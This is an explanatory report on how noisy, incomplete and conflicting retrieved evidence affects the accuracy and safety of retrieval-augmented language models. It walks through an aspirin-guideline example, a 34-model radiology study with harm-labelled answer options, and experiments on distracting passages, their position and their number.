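# How conflicting and noisy evidence affects the safety of retrieval-augmented language models

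## How retrieval-augmented systems use evidence and what counts as unsafe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Operators can update such an index without retraining the model, and readers can inspect the passages behind an answer. Both advantages matter in medicine, where guidelines change often. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn et al., 2025) lists clinical question answering, trial screening and triage among the medical uses of RAG.

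A RAG system draws on two sources of information, parametric knowledge and the context. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and stores in its parameters. The context is the text the model receives along with the question, including any retrieved documents. A model that answers closed-book, with no documents, relies only on its parametric knowledge. When the system retrieves documents, the answer also depends on what the search returned.

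### One question, from search to answer

Suppose a healthy 72-year-old man asks whether he should start taking daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. In *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that issues guidance on preventive care, recommends against starting at 60 or older. Aspirin lowers the risk of a non-fatal heart attack but raises the risk of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%, and bleeding becomes more common with age. In the panel's modelling, people who started in their seventies lost healthy years of life at essentially every level of heart risk.

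Before a user asks a question, the system's operators choose the documents, split them into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. When the question comes in, the software converts it into a vector too and retrieves the passages with the nearest vectors, commonly the top five or ten.

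Newer systems add steps to this search. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a pipeline that combines vector search with keyword search, so that it can match exact drug names as well as similar meanings. A second model can then rerank the passages by relevance to the question. Some systems also rewrite the question before searching, or let the model request another round of retrieval when the first looks insufficient.

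The system then adds the passages to the model's input. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) write this step as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where q is the question, D is the set of retrieved documents and i is an instruction, such as to use only those documents. The system joins these into one text (⊕), and the model G generates the response r from it. Without retrieval, the input contains only an instruction and the question.

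Nothing in this sequence tests whether a passage is true. The mathematics of the original system makes the gap easy to see. In one version, Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer y to a question x roughly as

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the top retrieved passages z. The first factor grows with the match between the question's vector and the passage's. The second is the probability that the generator produces y when it receives the question together with that passage. A false passage that closely matches the question therefore gets a high weight, and no third factor brings it down. Training did steer the search towards passages that had helped to produce known answers, but that is an indirect guide to truth at best. In the simpler arrangement that An and colleagues describe, all the top passages enter the input together, and even these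 weights drop out.

A model can still give an answer that contradicts a false passage, because its parametric knowledge may conflict with the passage. But any weighing of the two happens within the computation that generates the answer and leaves no record. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If a retrieved passage asserts this and the model answers "no", the answer alone doesn't show whether the model detected the error or ignored the passage and drew on memory. Similarly, the answer "do not start" in the aspirin example may rest on the retrieved guideline or on something the model learned in training. Standard RAG has no separate check on passages, but builders can add one, such as an evaluator that sorts them into correct, ambiguous and incorrect before the model answers.

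### Four kinds of evidence

Clean evidence is short, correct text that someone has written or chosen to support the right answer. For the 72-year-old man, an example is the panel's one-sentence recommendation for people aged 60 or older. Researchers often write such evidence already knowing the right answer, so it is useful for finding a model's best performance but does not closely resemble what a search engine returns.

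Distracting evidence is on or near the topic but does not help answer the question, and it may suggest a wrong answer. An obvious example is a passage about aspirin for people who have already had a heart attack, since doctors widely use the drug for them but the questioner has not had one. A subtler example is the 2022 guideline's advice that people who already take aspirin might consider stopping at around 75. The advice is accurate, but out of context it could suggest that a man of 72 would benefit from taking aspirin for another three years.

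Evidence is incomplete when it does not contain enough to answer the question. Suppose the question is about a man of 72, and the search returns only the panel's recommendation for adults aged 40 to 59, which leaves the decision to the individual if heart risk is high enough. The recommendation does not cover him, but a model may apply it to him anyway, so the passage can also be distracting. Both labels can apply because "distracting" describes a single passage, while "incomplete" describes the whole set of documents.

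*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness precisely. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. Sufficient context can still support a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately did not require the answer to be correct, because a working system has no answer key to compare its documents against.

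Conflicting evidence contradicts itself or the model's parametric knowledge. For example, the USPSTF's *Aspirin for the Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (2009) recommended aspirin for men aged 45 to 79 when the expected benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding. For men in their seventies, it set that threshold at a 12% risk of coronary heart disease over ten years. The page is still online, with a notice at the top saying that it is out of date and that the 2022 statement replaces it. But a RAG system splits pages into passages, and passages from further down the page don't include the notice. One of these passages concludes that "there is high certainty that the net benefit is substantial" for men of the right age and risk, and it matches a question about preventive aspirin about as well as the current guideline does.

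What happens next depends on what else the system has. If the search returns both guidelines, the conflict is document against document, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls inter-context conflict. If it returns only the old one, and the model learned the new recommendation in training, the conflict is document against model, or context-memory conflict. (A model's parametric knowledge can also be inconsistent with itself, but that trouble exists without any documents.)

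In the second case, either the documents or the model may be right, so a rule of always trusting one of them is unsafe. The document is right if the search returns the 2022 guideline and an old model learned the 2009 advice, but the model is right if it learned the 2022 guideline and the search returns the 2009 advice. When documents conflict with each other, their dates can help, and so can the replacement notice if it is kept when the document is split. Joren and colleagues define a context with several plausible answers as sufficient only if it also contains the information needed to distinguish between them.

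The old guideline is an ordinary defect because nobody planted it. It was sound advice given the evidence at the time, but it is now out of date. In deliberate poisoning, an attacker inserts false or harmful documents into the store so that the search will return them. The model could receive identical text in both cases, but the remedies differ, because keeping attackers out does not fix a superseded guideline or a passage that has lost its heading. An and colleagues point out that research on the safety of RAG has mostly concerned poisoning, and they study a carefully controlled collection instead. Ordinary defects are the main subject here too.

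### Harmful errors and harmful compliance

"Unsafe" has two meanings in the literature on retrieval-augmented systems. In the first, the question is legitimate, but the answer is wrong in a way that could hurt someone. For example, a 72-year-old man asks in good faith whether to take aspirin, the system tells him to start, and he bleeds. In the second, the request itself is dangerous and the system should not have fulfilled it. If the same man asked how to poison a relative with aspirin without leaving traces, an accurate answer would be unsafe. This is called harmful compliance, and An and colleagues measure it with questions that a model should decline with or without documents.

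More knowledge helps with the first problem but can worsen the second, because a search that is better at finding the right guideline for the man would also be better at finding a working method for a poisoner.

Each kind of danger calls for a different way of declining to answer. A system abstains when the evidence or its knowledge is insufficient, and refuses when the request is dangerous. If the system finds only the advice for people in their forties and fifties, and the model has no reliable knowledge of its own, it should abstain, though new documents could change that. It should refuse the poisoner however good the documents are. Both can produce the same reply, "I can't help with that", so a test that counts every such reply as safe behaviour mixes up two different abilities. It would also count a system as cautious when the system had failed to extract answers from its documents.

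Thakur and colleagues distinguish abstention, in which the model admits that it lacks the knowledge to answer, from premise denial, in which it asserts without support that the thing in the question does not exist. Asked for the dose of a drug that regulators approved last month, a system with older documents might answer that there is no such drug. That reply gives no dose, but it makes an unsupported claim that could lead a patient with a prescription to stop taking the drug. Inventing a dose would be a third outcome. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) deals with questions where abstention is right for some parts and wrong for others. If a man asks about taking aspirin and whether it is compatible with his blood pressure tablets, a guideline may answer the first question but not the second.

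Researchers do not fully agree on when a model should abstain. Joren and colleagues want an answer whenever the context and the model's parametric knowledge together suffice. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the model should answer when its documents are supportive or merely degraded, and abstain when they are missing or misleading. If a model learned the 2022 recommendation but receives only the 2009 passage, "do not start" is a good answer under the first standard, while the second calls for abstention. The stricter standard suits a hospital that wants every statement traceable to a document, but it can leave a person who needs help quickly without an answer that the system could have given.

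### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal harm

Accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly, gives every wrong answer the same weight, even though some wrong answers are far more harmful to a patient than others. If the system wrongly tells the man to repeat a cholesterol test before deciding about aspirin, he loses a morning. Telling him to start aspirin while he keeps taking ibuprofen for his knees is much more dangerous. According to the USPSTF, combining aspirin with a drug of ibuprofen's class roughly quadruples the risk of serious gastrointestinal bleeding compared with aspirin alone.

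*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a radiology test of 34 models, defines a high-risk error as a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on it. The term covers potential harm rather than actual injuries, so clinicians have to judge in advance which wrong answers qualify. The paper also singles out dangerous overconfidence, where a model gives a wrong and clinically risky answer consistently when asked repeatedly, so a user who asks again to check would get the same bad advice.

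Accuracy scores can leave out a lot. In an invented example, two systems answer the same 100 medical questions. System A then answers them again after someone adds a distracting sentence to its documents.

| | Correct | Wrong, little harm | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| System B | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| System A, distracting sentence added | 89 | 7 | 4 |

Systems A and B both answer 10% of questions incorrectly, but 10% of A's errors and 70% of B's are high-risk, meaning they could seriously hurt someone. The rate of high-risk errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are high-risk, so it is 1% for A and 7% for B. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the error rate.

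The third row is more troubling for anyone who monitors a system by its accuracy. Accuracy fell by only one point, which on 100 questions could easily be chance, but high-risk errors rose from one to four. One of the three new high-risk errors replaced a correct answer. The other two replaced fairly harmless mistakes, so they had no effect on accuracy.

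## What one distracting sentence did to 34 models in a radiology test

Wind and colleagues ran a real comparison like the invented one between systems A and B. Their study, SaFE-Scale, gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions that differed only in the text before the question. Two of the conditions were identical except for one distracting sentence. Average accuracy was 94.1% without the sentence and 92.5% with it, and high-risk errors rose from 2.6% to 3.5% of answers.

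One distracting statement increased the models' dangerous errors and their overall errors by nearly the same proportion. Wind and colleagues conclude that it increases dangerous failures "before any large accuracy collapse becomes visible", but these results make it doubtful that safety declined before accuracy did.

### A harm label on every answer

For their question set, RadSaFE-200, Wind and colleagues took 104 questions from an earlier test of retrieval in radiology and 65 board-style questions from the Technical University of Munich. A radiologist on the team wrote the other 31 from cases on Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Each question describes the findings in words, without images, and offers four or five answers. More than half of the questions ask for a diagnosis.

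Before any model ran, the same radiologist gave each of the 865 answer options three yes-or-no labels. The radiologist labeled 289 options high-risk, meaning that a model would make a high-risk error by choosing them. The stricter unsafe label applies to 85 options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The third label marks options that contradict the clean evidence for the question.

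One question describes a newborn girl whose chest X-ray shows an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel. The right answer is scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung and its veins. Two of the three wrong options are high-risk because they would change the baby's treatment, in one case leading to urgent surgical assessment. The third is an overlapping congenital condition that would not by itself change what doctors do, so picking it lowers a model's accuracy but does not count as a high-risk error.

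For a single answer, the formula is

HighRisk = 1[ŷ ≠ y] × H(ŷ),

where ŷ is the option the model chose and y is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if the choice is wrong and 0 if it is right. H(ŷ) is 1 if the chosen option has the high-risk label and 0 if it doesn't. The product is therefore 1 only for a choice that is both wrong and high-risk. A model's high-risk error rate is the average of this product over the 200 questions, and the headline figures are averages over the models.

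In 62 of the 200 questions, no option is labelled high-risk, so a model cannot make a high-risk error there. A reply that contains no recognisable option is also never counted as high-risk, only as wrong.

To measure dangerous overconfidence, Wind and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, 20 times for most models.

The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, MedGemma, DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss families. All have weights that anyone can download. Wind and colleagues tested them in March and April 2026 and told every model to output only the letter of its answer. Models built for step-by-step reasoning could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) first, but the others were limited to ten, too few to reason in writing about an odd sentence.

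### Clean evidence and the added sentence

The radiologist knew the correct answers when he wrote the clean evidence. For each question, he briefly explained why the correct option is right, without giving its letter. Half of these explanations are 32 words or shorter. Wind and colleagues treat the clean-evidence condition as an upper bound.

The study's "conflict evidence" was the clean note plus one sentence that was distracting, partially conflicting or less relevant. The radiologist could add only sentences that left the diagnosis unchanged and the right option still clearly right.

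One published example is a question about narrowed leg arteries. The correct option is that patients should take two anti-clotting drugs after receiving a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. The clean note says that this treatment reduces the risk of a blockage and that current guidelines recommend it. The added sentence says that the recommended duration may differ between drug-coated and bare-metal stents in the thigh. This is a side issue and supports none of the wrong options, such as going straight to bypass surgery if a stent narrows again.

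By this report's definitions, such a sentence is distracting but hardly conflicting, despite the name of the condition, so the test is mild. Even this weak disturbance had an effect, which is notable, but the result cannot show how models behave when two documents directly contradict each other.

### Results under the six conditions

The other conditions were closed-book answering and three that supplied text prepared without knowledge of the answer. Standard RAG gave the models ten passages from Radiopaedia's reference articles. Agentic RAG gave them a report that other software had researched and written. The maximum-context condition supplied nearly as much text as each model could accept. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

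| Condition | Accuracy (%) | High-risk errors (%) | Dangerous overconfidence (%) | Unsafe answers (%) | Share of errors that are high-risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 45 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 44 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 47 |
| Standard RAG | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 40 |
| Agentic RAG | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 47 |
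| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 41 |

Clean evidence helped greatly, making all 34 models more accurate and less prone to high-risk errors than they were closed-book. Even with the distracting sentence, the models did far better than with any evidence found by search, because most of the note was still a correct explanation of the answer.

Filling the input with text barely changed accuracy. The 74.0% in the table is half a point above the closed-book result, while a supplementary analysis of only 32 of the models gives 73.2%, slightly below the closed-book result. Answers took about 50% longer. High-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 10.6%, so safety can also improve when accuracy barely changes. Some of that fall may come from the scoring, because if a very long input leads a model to return no valid option, the reply counts as an error but not a high-risk one.

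### More errors or worse errors?

High-risk errors grew somewhat faster than errors overall. They rose by about 35%, while the overall error rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%, an increase of about 27%. Comparing the 35% rise with the 1.6-point fall in accuracy would exaggerate the difference, because the fall is in percentage points and the rise is a proportion of a small number.

The identity from the earlier example separates the two effects:

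high-risk error rate = error rate × share of errors that are high-risk

The high-risk rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are high-risk. It was 2.6% with clean evidence (5.9% × 44%) and 3.5% with conflict evidence (7.5% × 47%). If the share had stayed at 44%, the additional errors alone would have raised the rate to about 3.3%. More errors therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the rise, and the larger high-risk share accounts for the rest.

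Even that fifth is uncertain, because the published averages have only one decimal place. The 2.6% could be anything from 2.55% to 2.65%, and the other figures could also be off by up to 0.05 percentage points. The rise in the share could therefore be as small as 45.3% to 45.7%, which is practically no change, or as large as 42.9% to 47.7%.

A share in the forties is also about what chance would produce. At most 289 of the set's 665 wrong options, or 43%, are high-risk, so a model that picked wrong options at random would have a high-risk share close to those in the table. There is therefore little sign that distraction drew models towards high-risk options in particular.

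The rise is also concentrated in very few questions. Of the roughly 61 additional high-risk errors among 6,800 answers, 34 came from three questions. On one of these, a chest case about cancer, one model made a high-risk error with the clean note, and 18 of the 34 models did so after the radiologist added his sentence. On the other 197 questions combined, high-risk errors rose by only about a sixth. If the radiologist had added different sentences to those three questions, the overall rise could have been much smaller, or larger if other questions had been as easily affected.

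The averages are also net figures, in which answers that went wrong cancel out answers that came right, so the share of answers that changed is probably larger than 1.6 points. On another chest question, for example, the number of models making high-risk errors fell from eleven to nine when the distracting sentence was present. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) counted changed answers directly in a test of medical diagnosis. Adding repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text with no new diagnostic information changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of the diagnoses, depending on the model and the kind of text.

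SaFE-Scale does not show that safety fails before accuracy does, because it tested only one level of added distraction, and both measures had already changed at that level. To show that safety fails first, an experiment would have to increase the distraction in steps and find a level at which harm had grown but accuracy had not changed.

### The agentic report, which raised accuracy and confident errors together

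The move from standard to agentic RAG is better evidence that accuracy can improve while safety gets worse. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%, and dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

The error rate fell from 24.0% to 21.9%. If the high-risk share of errors had stayed at 40%, the high-risk error rate would have fallen to about 8.8%. But that share rose to 47%, so the high-risk error rate went up. The rise in the share is too large to be explained by rounding.

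*Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software produces its reports. A supervising module assigns each answer option to a separate research module, which searches Radiopaedia, rewrites its query if necessary, and drafts a section with evidence for and against that option. The supervising module then joins the sections into one report with an introduction and a conclusion. In SaFE-Scale, the software produced one report per question, and all 34 models received it.

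This design may explain the confident errors. Each wrong option gets its own section with citations, and a plausible case for it could persuade many models at once. Neither study tested whether these sections cause the errors. The search results were often flawed too. In the 2025 study, a radiologist judged the retrieved text to be relevant and free of incorrect or off-topic content for only 48 of 104 questions.

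The results for individual questions fit this explanation. On one chest question, six models made a high-risk error with standard RAG, and all 34 did with the agentic report. On a head and neck question, the agentic report instead reduced the number from 18 to none. One report can evidently cause or prevent high-risk errors in almost all the models, so testing 34 models on the same report is much closer to running one trial than 34.

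The increase in high-risk errors therefore depends on a few questions. It comes to about 48 answers across the 34 models, and two questions alone added 55. When Wind and colleagues left out the 31 new questions to check for overlap with Radiopaedia, the increase disappeared, and both kinds of RAG gave 10.2% high-risk errors. Accuracy still rose by three points on the remaining 169 questions, and dangerous overconfidence still increased from 6.2% to 8.0%.

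Agentic RAG did produce slightly fewer unsafe answers, and answers that contradicted the clean evidence fell from 11.7% to 9.0%. Its rate of dangerous overconfidence also looks no worse when compared with that of a system that retrieved only one passage, which was 8.2%. The safest conclusion is that agentic RAG improved accuracy without a matching improvement in safety, and that it made dangerous errors more consistent.

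### Three ways safety can worsen while accuracy looks fine

When a system is right most of the time, a small drop in accuracy means a large proportional increase in errors, and rare harms increase with them. A fall from 94.1% to 92.5% means 75 wrong answers per thousand questions instead of 59, and 35 high-risk ones instead of 26. The effect is stronger in more accurate systems. At 99% accuracy, losing one point doubles the number of errors. This explains most of what happened when the radiologist added his distracting sentence, and a monitor could catch it by tracking the error rate instead of accuracy.

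Counting errors alone would not show whether dangerous mistakes had replaced harmless ones. Given conflict evidence, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B tied at 93.9% accuracy, but Qwen made 3 high-risk errors in 200 answers and Llama made 8. With counts this small, much of the difference could be due to chance.

A study from another field found only a weak tendency of this kind. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a retrieval system on 150 questions about building rules and gave life-safety questions three times the weight of general ones. The weighting raised the error rate by about 4% on average, compared with the roughly 17% expected if errors had concentrated on life-safety questions as much as possible. In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the result was consistent with no concentration at all, given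 the margin of uncertainty.

A system can also become less safe by abstaining less. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 74 right, abstains on 20 and makes 6 errors, 2 of them high-risk. It then receives documents that encourage it to answer everything, and it gets 12 of the 20 questions it had skipped right and 8 wrong, 4 of them high-risk. Accuracy rises from 74% to 86%, but high-risk errors triple from 2 to 6. A test that counts only correct answers would show this as an improvement, because it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

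SaFE-Scale can show little about abstention because the models had no option to abstain. The closest they could come was a reply that did not select a valid option. If the agentic reports turned some of those replies into definite choices, part of the shift from 40% to 47% would reflect fewer non-answers rather than worse judgement. The study's main averages do not separate these effects.

Doubt can disappear even if the number of dangerous errors stays the same. With standard RAG there were about 59 cases of dangerous overconfidence for every 100 high-risk errors, and with agentic RAG there were about 78. (The ratio is approximate, because the two measures come from different runs of the same model.)

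A model can stop refusing requests that it should refuse without any change in its accuracy score, because an ordinary set of medical questions contains no such requests.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested instructions to consider whether the evidence is sufficient before answering, using four newer, closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence but also lowered diagnostic accuracy on questions that did have an answer. The paper describes the drop in Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy as a collapse, though it treats the size of all these losses as provisional because a single automated judge did the scoring.

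### How far to trust the labels

Every safety figure in SaFE-Scale depends on one radiologist's judgement of which options are dangerous. A second radiologist, who was not board-certified, relabelled all 865 options without seeing the first radiologist's labels. The two agreed on the high-risk label for 59.8% of the options. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.29.

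The second reader accepted 269 of the first reader's 289 high-risk labels and added more than 300, so he rated 69% of all options high-risk. If nearly all of these are wrong options, about nine in ten wrong options would count as dangerous. The high-risk error rate would then closely follow the ordinary error rate, and accuracy and safety could hardly diverge. The divergence in the published results therefore depends partly on where the first reader set the threshold for high risk.

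Medical experts often disagree about safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study of health advice in Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about whether advice was safe than about its other qualities, with kappa values of 0.44 to 0.50. Using finer categories also changes the results. For *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two board-certified radiologists rated the wrong options in 169 of the same questions as low, moderate or high severity. Of 572 wrong answers, 31% were rated high severity and 42% moderate.

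Automated judges do not remove the problem. In the study of evidence-sufficiency instructions, clinicians confirmed only about 15% of the cases that the main automated judge flagged as unsafe overconfidence. With a fixed label on each option, the same answer at least always gets the same score, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

These comparisons are still descriptive. Wind and colleagues calculated uncertainty ranges for each model's accuracy but did not test whether the changes between conditions were statistically significant. That is a serious gap for differences of one or two points, because the results depend so heavily on a few questions.

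The study also provides no direct evidence on the leading closed models. In the 2025 study, the agentic pipeline raised GPT-5's accuracy on 104 of these questions from 82% to 88%, but without harm labels we cannot tell whether its dangerous errors also fell.

### Does the evidence matter more than the model?

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions*, Wind and colleagues also conclude more broadly that safety depends more on how people deploy a model than on which model they choose. They base this partly on a calculation that divides the variation in results among possible sources. For high-risk errors, deployment condition accounts for 45% of the variation and model family for 8%. The 45% looks like the strongest figure in support of the study's title.

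That number depends heavily on which conditions the researchers included. The calculation adds up the squared distances between each condition's average and the overall average. For high-risk errors, the six averages are 12.0, 2.6, 3.5, 9.6, 10.3 and 10.6. The overall average is 8.1, and the squared distances add up to about 80. Without the clean and conflict conditions, the remaining averages lie between 9.6 and 12.0, and the sum drops to about 3.

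The share credited to deployment condition would then fall from 45% to between 3% and 5%. The exact figure depends on how much of the variation between models occurs in the four remaining conditions, which should be at least two-thirds because models differed much less when they had the answer explained to them. Model family would probably account for a larger share than deployment condition. A hospital could use only the four remaining conditions, because nobody can explain the right answer before knowing it.

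The 8% for model family excludes differences within a family, such as those between Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 235 billion parameters. Those differences are part of the 43% that the calculation leaves unexplained. Everything except deployment condition adds up to 55%, so even with all six conditions included, models that received the same kind of evidence differed from one another more than the conditions did.

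Models still benefited from short, correct and relevant text, which raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. A later review, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), cites the study's caveat that its result "does not imply that model scale is irrelevant". In one model family, both evidence and scale reduced high-risk errors. Without documents, Qwen-3-4B made such errors on 13.5% of the questions. Adding ten retrieved passages cut that to 9.0%, switching to the larger Qwen-3-32B without documents cut it to 8.0%, and doing both cut it to 5.5%.

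## Distracting and missing evidence

The distracting sentence in SaFE-Scale was an easy test because it came with a note explaining the right answer. A real search often returns passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, and sometimes none of the passages contain the answer. Most experiments on these two defects use general-knowledge questions. The experiments below scored answers as right or wrong, and some also counted abstentions, but none rated how harmful a wrong answer would be.

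An early example is *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), by Freda Shi and colleagues. According to Joren and colleagues, the experiment added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. The problems still contained everything needed to solve them, so missing evidence could not explain the models' errors.

### Why near misses mislead more than random text

To measure how strongly a passage distracts a model, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give the model a question and one passage that does not answer it. The instructions are to answer from the passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it contains no answer. The distracting effect of passage p on question q is

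DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. A score near 0 means that the model almost always recognises the passage as useless. The score does not separate wrong answers from right ones that the model remembered from training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it to compare passages for the same question, where the model's memory is the same each time.

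Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia for answers to questions from four public collections, removed every passage that contained or implied the right answer, and scored how distracting the remaining passages were. Useless passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Reranking the results made the useless passages in the top five even more distracting. The researchers explain this as a selection effect. Unlike a random passage, a useless passage near the top got there by misleading the search software, and whatever misleads the software can also mislead the language model.

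Better search can therefore make the remaining mistakes worse. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) had reported a sign of this. Llama-2-7B answered 42.8% of questions correctly when given the correct passage and one useless passage from the original search model, but 40.7% when the useless passage came from a search model trained specifically on near misses.

Closeness to the topic is only part of the explanation. Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage. The least distracting kind discussed a related topic, and the most distracting kind gave a wrong answer to the exact question with a disclaimer. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". A passage about Willie Nelson's other film songs did not mislead the model. But when another passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first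 appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, even though the input also contained a passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A health leaflet that repeats a myth in order to correct it could have the same effect.

Amiraz and colleagues tested distracting passages alongside the correct one, using either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). Across seven models, weak distractors lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and hard ones by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the smallest loss from hard distractors, but its error rate still rose from 18.9% to 24.8%. The same passages tended to distract different models, so asking a second model to check the answer may offer less protection than it seems to.

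Two newer experiments complicate these findings. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) replaced a key passage with a random one, one similar to the question, or one similar to the removed passage. Qwen-3 8B answered 35.4% of about 99 questions correctly in all three cases. But each replacement removed the right evidence, and that loss may have outweighed any difference between the replacements. The random passages were also not very random if they came from the candidate paragraphs that the question set, HotpotQA, supplies for each question, since many of those were chosen as distractors.

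In the other experiment, *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) added two or three off-topic sentences to documents that stated the correct answer. It tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.0 for Qwen3-32B, 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model did worst when the added sentences were furthest from the subject, the opposite of what the selection effect predicts. The other four models did not show this pattern, so it may be a weakness of small models.

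The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, was the only one that Yang and colleagues class as tuned for reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 1.0 point, the same as Qwen3-32B's, so reasoning gave it no apparent extra protection. This small loss raised its errors from about one in 700 answers to seven or eight in 700. The distracting sentences did not propose a rival answer, so the result is only weak evidence of how well reasoning models resist the hard distractors that Amiraz and colleagues used.

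### Number, position and length

Cuconasu and colleagues also varied how many useless passages the model received and where the correct one stood among them. They used 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, and four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The question always came at the end of the input, so a correct passage in last place was right next to it. These are the accuracy figures for Llama-2-7B, in per cent:

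| Useless passages added | Distracting: correct one last | Distracting: middle | Distracting: first | Random: correct one last | Random: middle | Random: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | – | 45.9 | 48.6 | – | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 55.8 | 36.8 | 33.9 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 55.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 |

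When the correct passage came last, the first distracting passage lowered accuracy by almost 14 points, and the next 17 together lowered it by another 5. With 18 distracting passages, moving the correct passage from the middle to the end more than doubled accuracy, so its position mattered more than the number of distracting passages.

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that models struggle to use information in the middle of long inputs. The results from Cuconasu and colleagues only partly agree. With distracting passages, the middle was usually the worst position for the correct passage, but with a few random passages, Llama-2-7B did better when the correct passage was in the middle than when it came first.

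Each passage was about 100 words long, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more passages from the effect of more text. It does isolate the effect of content, because the random and distracting passages in each row are equal in number and similar in length. With 18 passages, distracting text lowered the score by 18 points more than random text did when the correct passage came last, and by 11 or 12 points more in the other positions. Random text still lowered the score by almost 27 points when the correct passage was in the middle, so a model can evidently fail to use the correct passage even when nothing nearby suggests a wrong answer.

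The usual remedy for a poor search is to retrieve more passages, but this has limited value if the model cannot use them. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this remedy with a keyword search. The top result contained a correct answer for 30% of the questions, and at least one of the top ten did for 67%. With more passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose only from 20.1% to 24.5%. Similarly, in SaFE-Scale, filling the input nearly to its limit left accuracy close to the closed-book level.

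### Why random text once seemed to help

With 14 random passages in front of the correct one, Llama-2-7B reached 58.6% accuracy, slightly more than with the correct passage alone. In a more realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues added 15 random passages to four that the search had returned, and accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3%. The paper's claim that random documents improve accuracy by up to 35% refers to this relative increase, which is a gain of less than 7 percentage points. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text might prevent a fault in the model's attention mechanism that leads to degenerate output, and they proposed adding random documents to search results. These results seem to contradict the findings above, since useless text should not help answer a question.

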